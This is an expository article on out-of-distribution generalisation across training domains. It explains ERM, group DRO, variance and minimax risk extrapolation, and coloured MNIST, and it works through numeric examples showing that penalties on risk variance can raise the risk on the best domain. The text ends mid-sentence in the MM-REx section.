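# Risk variance across training domains and out-of-distribution generalisation

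## Training domains, risks and unseen distributions

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a trained model to perform well on data from a different distribution than its training data. The standard theory of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict a target from an input, assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail when a diagnostic model is used in a hospital with different scanners, or a wildlife classifier is used in a new valley. When the training data come from several sources, the differences between those sources give some evidence of how the next one might differ. One family of methods uses this evidence by training a model to have an average loss that is both low on every source and similar across sources, although these two aims can conflict.

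A standard example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For one beach picture, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal". A few pictures are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on new images from those locations and from nine others in the same region. The error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. Background is therefore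 part of the problem but probably not all of it, since the error was still more than twice as high at the new locations.

Much larger models still have this problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 picture questions in which a companion object, a setting or some other misleading cue points to the wrong answer. None of the 15 vision-language models they tested beat random guessing (40.7%) on these questions, though the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The questions came from the mistakes of one of the tested models, GPT-4o, so the scores show that the failure exists but give little indication of how common it is. The tested models are also old by now, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same reliance on background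 as a continuing cause of models reporting objects that are not in the picture.

### Risk on one domain and on many

A domain is one source of data with its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and targets $Y$. Some papers say "environment" or "group" instead. A domain might be a hospital, a camera location or a year of collection. The risk of a predictor $f_\theta$ on domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

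$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for a loss function that scores one prediction against one target. A domain's risk is the average loss over its whole distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. With $m$ training domains there are $m$ training risks, $R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)$. Nobody can compute these exactly, so in practice one uses the average loss $\hat R_e(\theta)$ on the $n_e$ examples available from domain $e$.

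The default way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all the training data:

$$R_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(\theta), \qquad n=\sum_e n_e .$$

Each domain counts towards the average risk only in proportion to its number of examples. Two predictors with the same average are equally good by this measure, even if one does equally well on every domain and the other does very well on one and badly on another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that common practice discards the domain information even earlier. The handwriting samples behind the MNIST digit dataset came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also erased the information about what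 stays stable from one writer to another.

Domain generalisation, the problem studied here, is stricter than many related problems. In domain adaptation, the learner gets at least some unlabelled inputs from the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines domain generalisation as a setting where the learner gets no data from the test domain and has to rely on an assumption about what the training and test domains have in common.

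A common way of writing that assumption down is to name a set $\mathcal F$ of possible test distributions and to guard against the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; R^{\text{OOD}}_{\mathcal F}(\theta), \qquad R^{\text{OOD}}_{\mathcal F}(\theta)=\max_{e\in\mathcal F} R_e(\theta).$$

$\mathcal F$ is the perturbation set, known in operations research as the "ambiguity set". The idea predates its use in machine learning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

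The objective depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal F$. If $\mathcal F$ contains only the pooled training distribution, the worst case is the average case and the objective is the one ERM approximates. If it contains every distribution, the problem has no useful solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short argument for this. Suppose a region of inputs never occurs in training but does occur at test, and two worlds agree on all the training data but attach opposite labels to the inputs in that region. A learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same predictor, which must do badly on the region in at least one of them. Any method claimed to work on unseen domains therefore relies on some restriction of $\mathcal F$, whether or not it is stated. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) admits only mixtures of the training domains,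 while minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) extends beyond them.

### Two ways a distribution can change

Any joint distribution factors as $P_e(X,Y)=P_e(X)\,P_e(Y\mid X)$, and either or both factors can differ between domains. In covariate shift, the input distribution $P_e(X)$ changes while $P_e(Y\mid X)$, the dependence of the target on the input, stays fixed. A change in $P_e(Y\mid X)$ is called concept shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction.

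The same change in the data can be covariate shift or a change in how the target depends on the input, depending on which input one conditions on. Suppose, with Arjovsky and colleagues, that cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, and that the test pictures come from a coast where most cows stand on sand. A person who sees the whole photograph will call the animal a cow in all three places. The label given the whole image stays the same and only the mix of images changes, so this is covariate shift. Now suppose that the predictor uses only the colour of the background. How often a green background goes with a cow differs between the places, so the dependence of the target on this input does change.

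For some targets, the relationship between input and target can change across domains even when the full input is known. Arjovsky and colleagues mention an X-ray image paired with a biopsy result. The target comes from the biopsy rather than from someone reading the image, and the same faint shadow may indicate a tumour more often among patients referred by a specialist than in a general screening programme.

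Covariate shift and concept shift call for different remedies. Under pure covariate shift, the true $P(Y\mid X)$ is the best rule in every domain. A flexible model with enough data from every domain would learn it, so errors arise because the training data includes too few examples of some inputs (such as cows on beaches) or because the model is too small to fit them all. Under concept shift, the best rules for different domains conflict. More data from the training domains then only helps the model learn their rule more precisely, and to do well elsewhere it has to ignore some information that was useful in training.

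A spurious feature predicts the target in the training domains, but its relation to the target changes elsewhere. Such a feature can still be useful, as green grass is good evidence of a cow when cows are photographed in pastures. An invariant predictor uses only features $\Phi(X)$ whose relation to the target holds in every domain considered, meaning that $P_e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ is the same for all $e\in\mathcal F$. The animal's shape is presumably such a feature, unlike the colour of the ground.

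A predictor that ignores its input can be perfectly invariant, so invariance is useful only when risk is also reasonably low. A spurious feature can be detected only if its relationship to the label differs between training domains. Zhao illustrates this with a toy model in which a shortcut feature matches the label with probability $p_e$ in domain $e$. If $p_e$ is the same in all training domains, the training data cannot show that the shortcut is unstable. Similarly, if exactly 85% of the cow photos in each country had been taken on grass, comparing the countries would not have shown that grass is an unreliable cue.

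### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small task in which all of this can be worked out by hand, and much of the later literature uses it. They made it in three steps from MNIST's greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label according to its digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
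3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label 80% of the time in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Red stands for 1 and green for 0.

The order of the steps makes the task hard. Colour depends on the label after the flip, so it carries information about the noise that the digit's shape does not. A classifier that relies only on shape will be wrong a quarter of the time, even if it recognises every digit correctly.

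| Rule | Error, training domain 1 | Error, training domain 2 | Average training error | Error, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: answer 1 if red, 0 if green | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Ideal shape: answer 1 if the digit is 5 to 9 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

ERM minimises average error, so it selects the colour rule, which averages 15% against 25% for the alternative. Weighting the two training domains differently would not change this choice, because the colour rule has the lower error in each domain.

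The model combines the two cues, but its answers are the same as those of the colour rule. With domains of equal size, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data, which gives odds of 17 to 3 in favour of the label that colour suggests. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1. When the cues disagree, the odds still favour colour by 17 to 9, a probability of about 65%. Shape therefore changes the model's confidence but never its answer. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and arrive at this same predictor for ERM under squared loss. At test it gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, and its squared loss is roughly twice that of a predictor that always outputs zero, halfway between the two classes. Actual networks trained with ERM also score well below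 chance.

Coloured MNIST is a case of concept shift because the probability of a label given the whole image changes between domains. For example, the shape of a green 7 suggests label 1 and its colour suggests label 0. The probability that its label is 1 is 43% in the first training domain, 25% in the second and 96% at test, so the best prediction is 0 in both training domains and 1 in the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six image datasets in their benchmark, moving to a new domain changes the images but probably not the correct labelling. A changing correlation between colour and label does not by itself imply concept shift. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) made a variant in which the digit determines the label, the colour is random, and a filter keeps or drops each image depending on whether colour and label agree.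 The correlation still varies between domains, but the label given the full image stays the same, so the variant is a case of covariate shift.

Of the two rules in the table, the colour rule is better in any domain where colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. If $\mathcal F$ contains only such domains, a careful designer should choose colour. If $\mathcal F$ includes even one domain where agreement is below 75%, the shape rule has the better worst case. Agreement is 80% and 90% in the two training domains, so the colour rule is better in both. The case for shape therefore depends on believing that agreement may vary further at test than it did in training.

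Exchanging the colour rule for the shape rule raises the error from 20% to 25% in one training domain and from 10% to 25% in the other, which is clearly worse on average training error. The argument for the exchange is that the colour rule's errors differ between the two domains while the shape rule's do not, and this can be seen without any test data. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, built their methods on this clue, including variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which penalises the variance of the training risks. The clue is not conclusive, because the coin also has equal errors, and one domain may be harder than another for reasons unrelated to spurious features, such as a hospital whose scans are blurrier. It therefore remains to be settled when more equal training risks are worth accepting higher ones.

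## Why lowering the lowest risk makes the risks less alike

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues aim both to reduce the training risks and to make them more similar. They note that these aims can conflict, because lowering the risk in the domain where it is already lowest makes the risks less similar. A method that pursues both may therefore raise the risk in that domain, as happens in coloured MNIST when a model replaces the colour rule with the shape rule.

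The conflict is easiest to see from the gaps between pairs of domains. The variance of $m$ risks is the sum of the squared gaps over all pairs, divided by $m^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)^2 .$$

If the lowest risk falls and the others stay the same, its gap to every other risk widens while the remaining gaps do not change, so the variance rises. The standard deviation and the distance between the highest and lowest risk rise too, so using either in place of the variance would not remove the conflict. Lowering the highest risk reduces the variance until that risk reaches the average of the others.

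### The V-REx objective and its weights

V-REx adds the variance, multiplied by a constant $\beta\ge 0$, to the sum of the training risks:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ only the sum remains, which is ERM when the domains are of equal size. Krueger and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, so does the objective for every predictor whose risks are unequal. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies the variance penalty to directions that represent a concept inside language models, so that a direction does not fit one environment much better than another.

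The gradient of $J$ shows what the penalty does during training. Write $\bar R$ for the mean of the training risks. A small change in $R_e$ changes the variance by $\frac{2}{m}(R_e-\bar R)$ times that change. (It also shifts the mean, but this has no first-order effect because deviations from the mean add up to zero.) The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla J=\sum_{e=1}^{m}w_e\,\nabla R_e,\qquad w_e=1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e-\bar R).$$

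Under ERM with equal domains every weight is 1. V-REx keeps the total weight at $m$ but moves weight from domains with below-average risk to domains with above-average risk. If a domain is far enough below the mean, its weight becomes negative:

$$w_e<0\quad\text{when}\quad \bar R-R_e>\frac{m}{2\beta}.$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, so a domain with a positive weight pushes them towards lower risk on that domain, and one with a negative weight pushes them towards higher risk. A domain's risk can be up to $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean before its weight becomes negative, and doubling $\beta$ halves this tolerance.

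### Three domains

With three domains at risks 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and $\beta=10$, the mean risk is 0.5 and the tolerance is $3/20=0.15$. The lowest-risk domain is 0.3 below the mean, twice the tolerance, and the domains' weights are −1, 1 and 3, in the same order.

| Change | Risks | Sum | Variance | V-REx objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.060 | 2.10 |
| Lower the lowest risk | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.082 | 2.22 |
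| Raise the lowest risk | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.042 | 2.02 |
| Lower all three | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 1.17 |

Lowering only the lowest risk, from 0.2 to 0.1, reduces the ERM objective, which is the sum of the risks, from 1.5 to 1.4. An objective that depends only on the worst domain, such as group DRO's, stays the same whether the lowest risk rises or falls, because the largest risk is still 0.8. The V-REx objective falls when the lowest risk rises to 0.3, even though the new predictor, with risks 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, does worse than the original on one training domain and no better on the others.

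With the other two risks fixed, the objective keeps falling as the lowest risk rises past 0.3, until that risk reaches 0.425, where its weight is zero. By then the risk on the best domain has more than doubled, with no improvement on the other two.

### When all the risks can fall together

Lowering the lowest risk raises the variance when the other risks stay fixed. In the last row of the table, the lowest risk halves but the variance falls by more than half, because the higher risks fall further. A feature that is useful in every domain can have this effect, particularly early in training when the model has learned little. If a vision model learns to recognise the outline of a cow, it may improve slightly on pasture pictures, where it already did well, and a great deal on beach pictures, so that both the risks and their variance fall.

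The domains share one set of parameters, so a negative weight on a domain does not guarantee that its risk will rise. If the gradients $\nabla R_e$ are identical, the weights add up to $m$, so the V-REx step is the same as the ERM step. All the risks then fall by the same amount, and the gaps between them do not change. The conflict appears when the gradients point in different directions.

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even slight disagreement between two domains can make it possible to reduce a variance-penalised objective by raising the lower risk. Their objective is the average risk plus $\lambda$ times the variance, which for two domains is V-REx with $\beta=2\lambda$, up to a constant factor. If the gradients of the two risks are not parallel, the parameters can move in a direction that raises the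 lower risk and, to first order, leaves the higher one unchanged. Moving that way reduces the objective if $\lambda$ exceeds one divided by the gap between the risks, so with a gap of 0.1, any $\lambda$ above 10 is enough. The theorem establishes that such a direction exists, but not that training follows it, since gradient descent takes the steepest direction, which may lower the higher risk as well.

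*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that the gradients of ERM and of several objectives for OOD generalisation generally conflict, at many penalty weights. The paper also points out that when one objective is added to the other as a penalty, some compromises between the two can't be reached with any weight. Suppose only three predictors are available, with sums of risks 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50 and variances 0.0025, 0.001 and 0. The second predictor beats the first only if $\beta$ is above 100, and beats the third only if $\beta$ is below 50. No value of $\beta$ therefore selects it, although neither of the others has both a lower sum and a lower variance.

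### Useful and useless increases

Raising the lowest risk is useful if the model gives up a rule that would have failed in other domains. The standard example is the colour rule in coloured MNIST. With error rates as the risks, the colour rule (0.20 and 0.10) has a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, and the shape rule (0.25 in both domains) has a sum of 0.50 and no variance. The V-REx objective is lower for the shape rule when $0.0025\,\beta$ exceeds the 0.20 difference between the sums, which happens when $\beta$ is above 80.

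The objective can also improve when a classifier simply makes more mistakes. A classifier that chooses among many diagnoses might be wrong on 20%, 50% and 80% of the scans from three hospitals. Scans from the first hospital carry a small printed mark that the classifier can detect. If it starts to misdiagnose one in eight of the marked scans it used to get right, its error at that hospital rises to 30% and the objective falls from 2.10 to 2.02, as in the table. The classifier has learned nothing about disease, and there is no reason to expect it to do better at a fourth hospital.

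Underfitting is a less contrived way to get the same result. A model that has not learned the features that make one domain easy will have more similar risks across domains than one that has. In the extreme case, a classifier assigns probability one half to each of two labels whatever the input. Its log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is 0.69 in every domain, so its risk variance is zero. Krueger and colleagues observed that applying a strong penalty before the network has learned any predictive features pushes it towards a constant predictor and impedes further learning. Low risk can also reflect clean data rather than a shortcut, in which case raising it to match a noisier domain only adds errors.

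V-REx does not distinguish a useful increase from a useless one, because its objective depends only on the training risks. Two predictors with the same risks get the same score, whatever they rely on. Which kind of increase occurs depends on the changes available to the model and how the optimiser finds them. The sum of risks gives some protection, because among predictors whose risks are equal across domains, V-REx favours the one with the lowest risk. It therefore ranks the shape rule above a coin toss.

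A V-REx penalty seems to have increased risk uselessly when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B by reinforcement learning on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. Their domains were different forms of the same request. Some were multiple-choice or true/false questions that a program could mark, and others were open-ended prompts that another model had to judge. On safety prompts like those in training, accuracy was 96.9% without the penalty and 82.2% with it. The penalty was supposed to make the model's behaviour consistent across forms, but it reduced the share of requests handled correctly in every form from 71.2% to 35.4%. On differently constructed safety prompts, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.3%.

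Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty lowering performance on checkable questions to the level of open-ended ones. The results fit that explanation, and the damage was much smaller in mathematics, where most answers are checkable in every form. But the results do not prove it, because the reported accuracies average over all forms of a request and do not show which forms got worse. The two kinds of risk also came from different marking schemes, one reliable and one easy to game, so equal scores did not necessarily mean equally good answers.

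### Higher training risk and lower test risk

Krueger and colleagues show the useful kind of increase with networks trained on coloured MNIST for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) at different values of $\beta$. They plot each network's risk against the strength of the link between colour and label, and the plot becomes flatter as $\beta$ grows. The worst-case risk over the two training domains is lowest at $\beta=100$, so a designer who cared only about the worse training domain would choose that value. Networks trained with larger $\beta$ have higher training risks but do better at test.

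A short calculation explains why. In a domain where colour agrees with the label with probability $p$, a share $p$ of the examples are agreeing ones and the rest are disagreeing ones. The risk of any fixed predictor is therefore a straight-line function of $p$. Two points determine a line, so the risks $R_1$ at $p=0.8$ and $R_2$ at $p=0.9$ fix the risk at the test value $p=0.1$:

$$R_{\text{test}}=8R_1-7R_2 .$$

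The lowest training risk, $R_2$, has a weight of −7 in the test risk. If $R_1$ stays the same, raising $R_2$ by 0.01 lowers the test risk by 0.07. Raising both by 0.01 raises the test risk by 0.01, so underfitting both domains equally does not help.

The table below applies this to three ideal predictors that know how reliable shape and colour are. The risks are log losses.

| Predictor | Risk, training domain 1 | Risk, training domain 2 | Test risk |
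|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average training risk (ERM) | 0.423 | 0.286 | 1.381 |
| Lowest worst training risk | 0.415 | 0.308 | 1.169 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

Minimising the worst training risk lowers the test risk a little, because it reduces reliance on colour to the level that suits the first domain. Lowering the test risk further requires a higher risk in both training domains. The predictor that uses only shape has the lowest risk of any predictor whose two training risks are equal, and its test risk is less than half that of the other two predictors.

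This works because the test domain lies on the same line as the training domains, which nothing in the training data guarantees. If the new domain differed in handwriting instead of colour, the formula would not apply and the higher training risk might bring no benefit.

### The levelling-down objection

Researchers on fairness in machine learning had already considered equal risks across groups, and the idea met a serious objection there, known as the levelling-down objection. The name comes from political philosophy, where critics of egalitarianism ask what is good about an equality reached by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods reach equality in this way.

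Their main example is an imagined system that predicts the risk of lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designers can first mark more of the uncertain Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. A gap may remain when further gains would reduce accuracy too much. The designers can still make the two detection rates equal by marking some white patients as low-risk, but this helps no one and makes the system miss more cancers among white patients.

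Levelling down of this kind can happen even when designers are careful. A rule that demands equal detection rates doesn't specify the common rate, so designers usually choose the most accurate system that satisfies the rule. Changing decisions reduces accuracy least in the cases where the classifier's confidence is lowest, and both groups have such cases. The most accurate solution therefore usually raises one group's detection rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. They also cite work on computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate for every group. Reports that give only the size of the gap don't show these losses. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for each group, which a system can meet by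 improving the groups below it.

In an earlier paper, *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) call a predictor perfectly fair if its risk is the same for every subgroup. They propose minimising the mean of the subgroup risks plus a measure of their spread. One property they say this objective should have is monotonicity, which means that raising a subgroup's risk never lowers the objective. V-REx lacks this property, since raising a risk from 0.2 to 0.3 in the three-domain example lowers its objective from 2.10 to 2.02.

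A theorem that they take from the mathematics of financial risk says when a spread penalty is safe: it must never exceed the distance between the largest risk and the mean. For two subgroups of equal size with risks $L_0$ and $L_1$, and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the standard deviation, the objective is

$$\frac{L_0+L_1}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,|L_0-L_1| .$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the larger of the two risks. Above 1, the weight on the smaller risk is negative and levelling down begins. V-REx has a similar limit. If every risk lies between 0 and 1, its weights cannot become negative as long as $\beta$ is at most $m^2/(2(m-1))$, which is 2 for two domains and 2.25 for three.

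Williamson and Menon themselves propose conditional value at risk, the average of the risks in the worst part of the distribution. A parameter sets the size of that part, from all the subgroups to only the worst one. If three subgroups have risks 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average of the worst two is 0.65. Raising the lowest risk from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't change that average, so harming the best-off subgroup doesn't improve the measure.

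Monotonicity protects the best-off group in the fairness setting, but it can hurt OOD generalisation. In coloured MNIST, colour gives a lower risk than shape in both training domains, so a monotone objective can never rank shape above colour, however much it emphasises the worse domain. Yet switching to shape is the one change that would help on the test domain. V-REx ranks shape higher only when $\beta$ is above 80, far beyond the limit of 2.

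The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose for language models has the same problem. They use the checkable questions as an anchor and treat the risk on them as a constant when computing the gradient of the penalty. The penalty can then move the open-ended answers towards the anchor, but it does not directly push the model to do worse on the anchor. On the differently constructed safety prompts, this raised the share of requests handled correctly in every form from 13.7% to 60.8%. The method made sense there because the designers had independent reasons to trust the anchor. In coloured MNIST, the domain with the lowest risk has that risk because the model relies on colour. Using that domain as the anchor would only put more weight on the other training domain, where colour also predicts the label better than shape does, so the model would keep the colour rule.

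Krueger and colleagues draw a distinction that answers the objection. In fairness, equal risk across the training groups is the goal, whereas they use it as a method for generalising to new domains. Raising the risk on the best training domain is then justified only if it lowers the risk on new domains. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for this, since they object to losses that bring about no gain for anyone else. Giving up the colour rule and deliberately misdiagnosing patients at the best hospital both make the training risks more equal, but only giving up the colour rule lowers the risk on new domains.

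The answer is weaker if the model will also keep serving its training domains. Raising the risk at the lowest-risk hospital harms only that hospital's patients, and better predictions at some future hospital do not compensate them. A designer could keep the original model for the known hospitals and use the V-REx model only at new ones, provided the system can distinguish between them.

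## From worst-case risk to extrapolated risk

Krueger and colleagues argue from three premises that equal training risks can protect a model on new domains:

1. The ways in which the training domains differ from one another are also the ways in which new domains will differ from them.
2. New domains may go further in those directions than any training domain does.
3. For a fixed predictor, risk is a linear function of the data distribution.

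If all three hold, a predictor with equal training risks keeps the same risk when the differences between domains are magnified. The first two premises are assumptions about the world, which the training data cannot confirm. The third is exact, because a risk is an average of losses, and each example counts in proportion to its probability. If weights $\lambda_e$ that sum to 1 combine the training distributions into a new one, the same weights combine the risks:

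$$P_{\text{new}}=\sum_{e}\lambda_e P_e\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_{\text{new}}=\sum_{e}\lambda_e R_e .$$

Some of the weights may be negative. Suppose that 30% of the scans are blurred at one hospital and 50% at another, and that the hospitals are otherwise alike. If 90% are blurred at a third such hospital, its distribution is three times the second hospital's minus twice the first's. A classifier with error rates of 14% and 18% at the first two hospitals will have an error rate of 3 × 18 − 2 × 14 = 26% at the third. A classifier with an error rate of 18% at both will also have 18% at the third.

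Krueger and colleagues support the second premise by noting that when points have many coordinates, a new point almost always falls outside the region that the earlier points enclose. Similarly, if domains differ in many attributes, a new domain will usually fall outside the range of the training domains.

The same fact weakens the first premise. Data from $m$ training domains can show at most $m-1$ independent directions of difference, so three hospitals show at most two. A fourth hospital probably differs in other ways as well. Its distribution is then a weighted combination of the training distributions plus a remainder, and equal training risks do not constrain the loss on the remainder.

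Krueger and colleagues give a small example of what equal risks require along the directions in which the training domains vary. The input is 0, 1 or 2, and the target is 0 or 1. The table adds numbers to their example.

| Share of examples | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Input 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Input 2, target 0 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Input 2, target 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% |

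Domains 1 and 2 differ only in the target that goes with input 2. Under log loss, their risks are equal only if the predictor gives target 1 a probability of one half on that input, which means favouring neither target. ERM would give target 1 its pooled frequency, one third. Domains 1 and 3 differ only in how common inputs 0 and 1 are, so their risks are equal only if the average loss is the same on both inputs. Requiring equal losses is sensible if the model underfits one of the inputs, but if one is just noisier, the predictor has to do worse on the other to match it.

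### Group DRO and mixtures of domains

Group DRO keeps the first premise and drops the second. It guards against every mixture of the training domains, which means every combination whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$R_{\text{DRO}}(\theta)=\max_{\lambda_e\ge 0,\;\sum_e\lambda_e=1}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e R_e(\theta)=\max_e R_e(\theta).$$

The second equality holds because a weighted average of the domain risks cannot exceed the largest one, and equals it when all the weight is on the worst domain. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes this as a game in which an adversary picks the test distribution after the learner picks a predictor. The adversary can always do best by choosing a single training domain, so allowing mixtures does not increase the worst-case risk.

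This perturbation set is small compared with those of other robust methods. With only one training domain, robust methods commonly let the probability of each data point vary separately within some limit, so the distribution can vary in a very large number of directions. Group DRO allows at most one direction per domain, but it covers any kind of change that occurs between the training domains, whether in the inputs or in how the target depends on them.

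With large neural networks, the largest training risk can also be a poor guide to the largest test risk. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that when a network can fit all its training data, every training risk falls close to zero. Group DRO then has almost nothing to minimise, although the network may still do badly on new examples from some groups. Stronger regularisation, through a larger penalty on the weights or earlier stopping, restored the method's effect and raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Penalties on unequal risks have the same weakness, because risks that are all close to zero are also nearly equal.

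### MM-REx and negative weights

MM-REx adds the second premise by letting weights fall below zero, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$ that the designer chooses:

$$R_{\text{MM}}(\theta)=\max_{\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min},\;\sum_e\lambda_e=1}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e R_e(\theta).$$

The maximum has a closed form. Every domain must receive at least $\lambda_{\min}$, which uses up $m\lambda_{\min}$ of the total and leaves $1-m\lambda_{\min}$ to distribute freely. The worst case puts all of that on the domain with the largest risk:

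$$R_{\text{MM}}(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta).$$

Writing $\bar R$ for the mean of the training risks and $R_{\max}$ for the largest, this is the same as

$$R_{\text{MM}}=\bar R+(1-m\lambda_{\min})\,(R_{\max}-\bar R).$$

At $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ the objective is the mean risk, which is the ERM objective when domains are of equal size. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ it is the group DRO objective. Below zero, the penalty on spread exceeds the distance between the largest risk and the mean. Williamson and Menon give that distance as the limit on the penalty if raising a risk is never to lower the objective, so with any negative $\lambda_{\min}$, raising a risk other than the largest can lower the MM-REx objective. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the objective goes to infinity for every predictor with unequal risks.

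MM-REx gives the same weight to every domain except the worst. With risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the weights are −1, −1 and 3, whereas V-REx with $\beta=10$ gives the middle domain a weight of 1.

With three training domains, the mixtures form a triangle whose corners are the training distributions. MM-REx enlarges this triangle about its centre by a factor of $1-m\lambda_{\min}$, so $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ makes each side four times as long. If a predictor's risk is plotted as height above the triangle, it forms a flat sheet, possibly tilted, because risk is linear in the mixture weights. Group DRO lowers the sheet's highest corner over the original triangle. MM-REx lowers the highest corner over the enlarged triangle, where the same tilt produces larger differences in height, so the best way to do that is often to level the sheet even if its average height rises.

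Some points of the enlarged triangle may not be real distributions. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with two independent yes-or-no features. The first is present in 40% or 60% of examples and the second in 10% or 90%, and the four combinations make four training domains. With $\lambda_{\min}=-\tfrac12$, the enlargement factor is 3. The first frequency then ranges from 20% to 80%, which is possible, but the second ranges from −70% to 170%. The weighted sum of risks can still be computed where a frequency is below 0% or above 100%, but it isn't the risk on any domain that could occur.

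Guarding against impossible domains can make a predictor too cautious. It also complicates the optimisation, because a non-negative combination of convex (bowl-shaped) risks is convex, but one with negative weights may not be. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that finding a predictor that does well over all such combinations is NP-hard.

The construction also applies to other quantities that are linear in the distribution. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) adapted it to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that seeks a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. The usual IRM penalty is the square of an average gradient, so it is not linear. They made it linear by squaring each example's gradient before averaging, then applied the closed form above. When targets are noisy, the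 gradients of individual examples can cancel out on average while their squares do not, so the new penalty stays above zero for some predictors that the original would not penalise.

### Coloured MNIST as an extrapolation

The test risk in coloured MNIST, $R_{\text{test}}=8R_1-7R_2$, is an example of such extrapolation, because the test distribution is exactly 8 times the first training distribution minus 7 times the second. One can check this for the whole distribution, not only the colours, in the two-bit version of the task from Kamath and colleagues.

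| Shape and label | Colour and label | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | 8 × first − 7 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 60% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Agree | Disagree | 15% | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Disagree | Agree | 20% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Disagree | Disagree | 5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The last column is the test distribution, and all its entries are positive, so the extrapolation here leads to a domain that can occur.

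Group DRO compares the largest training errors, 20% for colour and 25% for shape, and selects colour. For the colour rule, the MM-REx objective is

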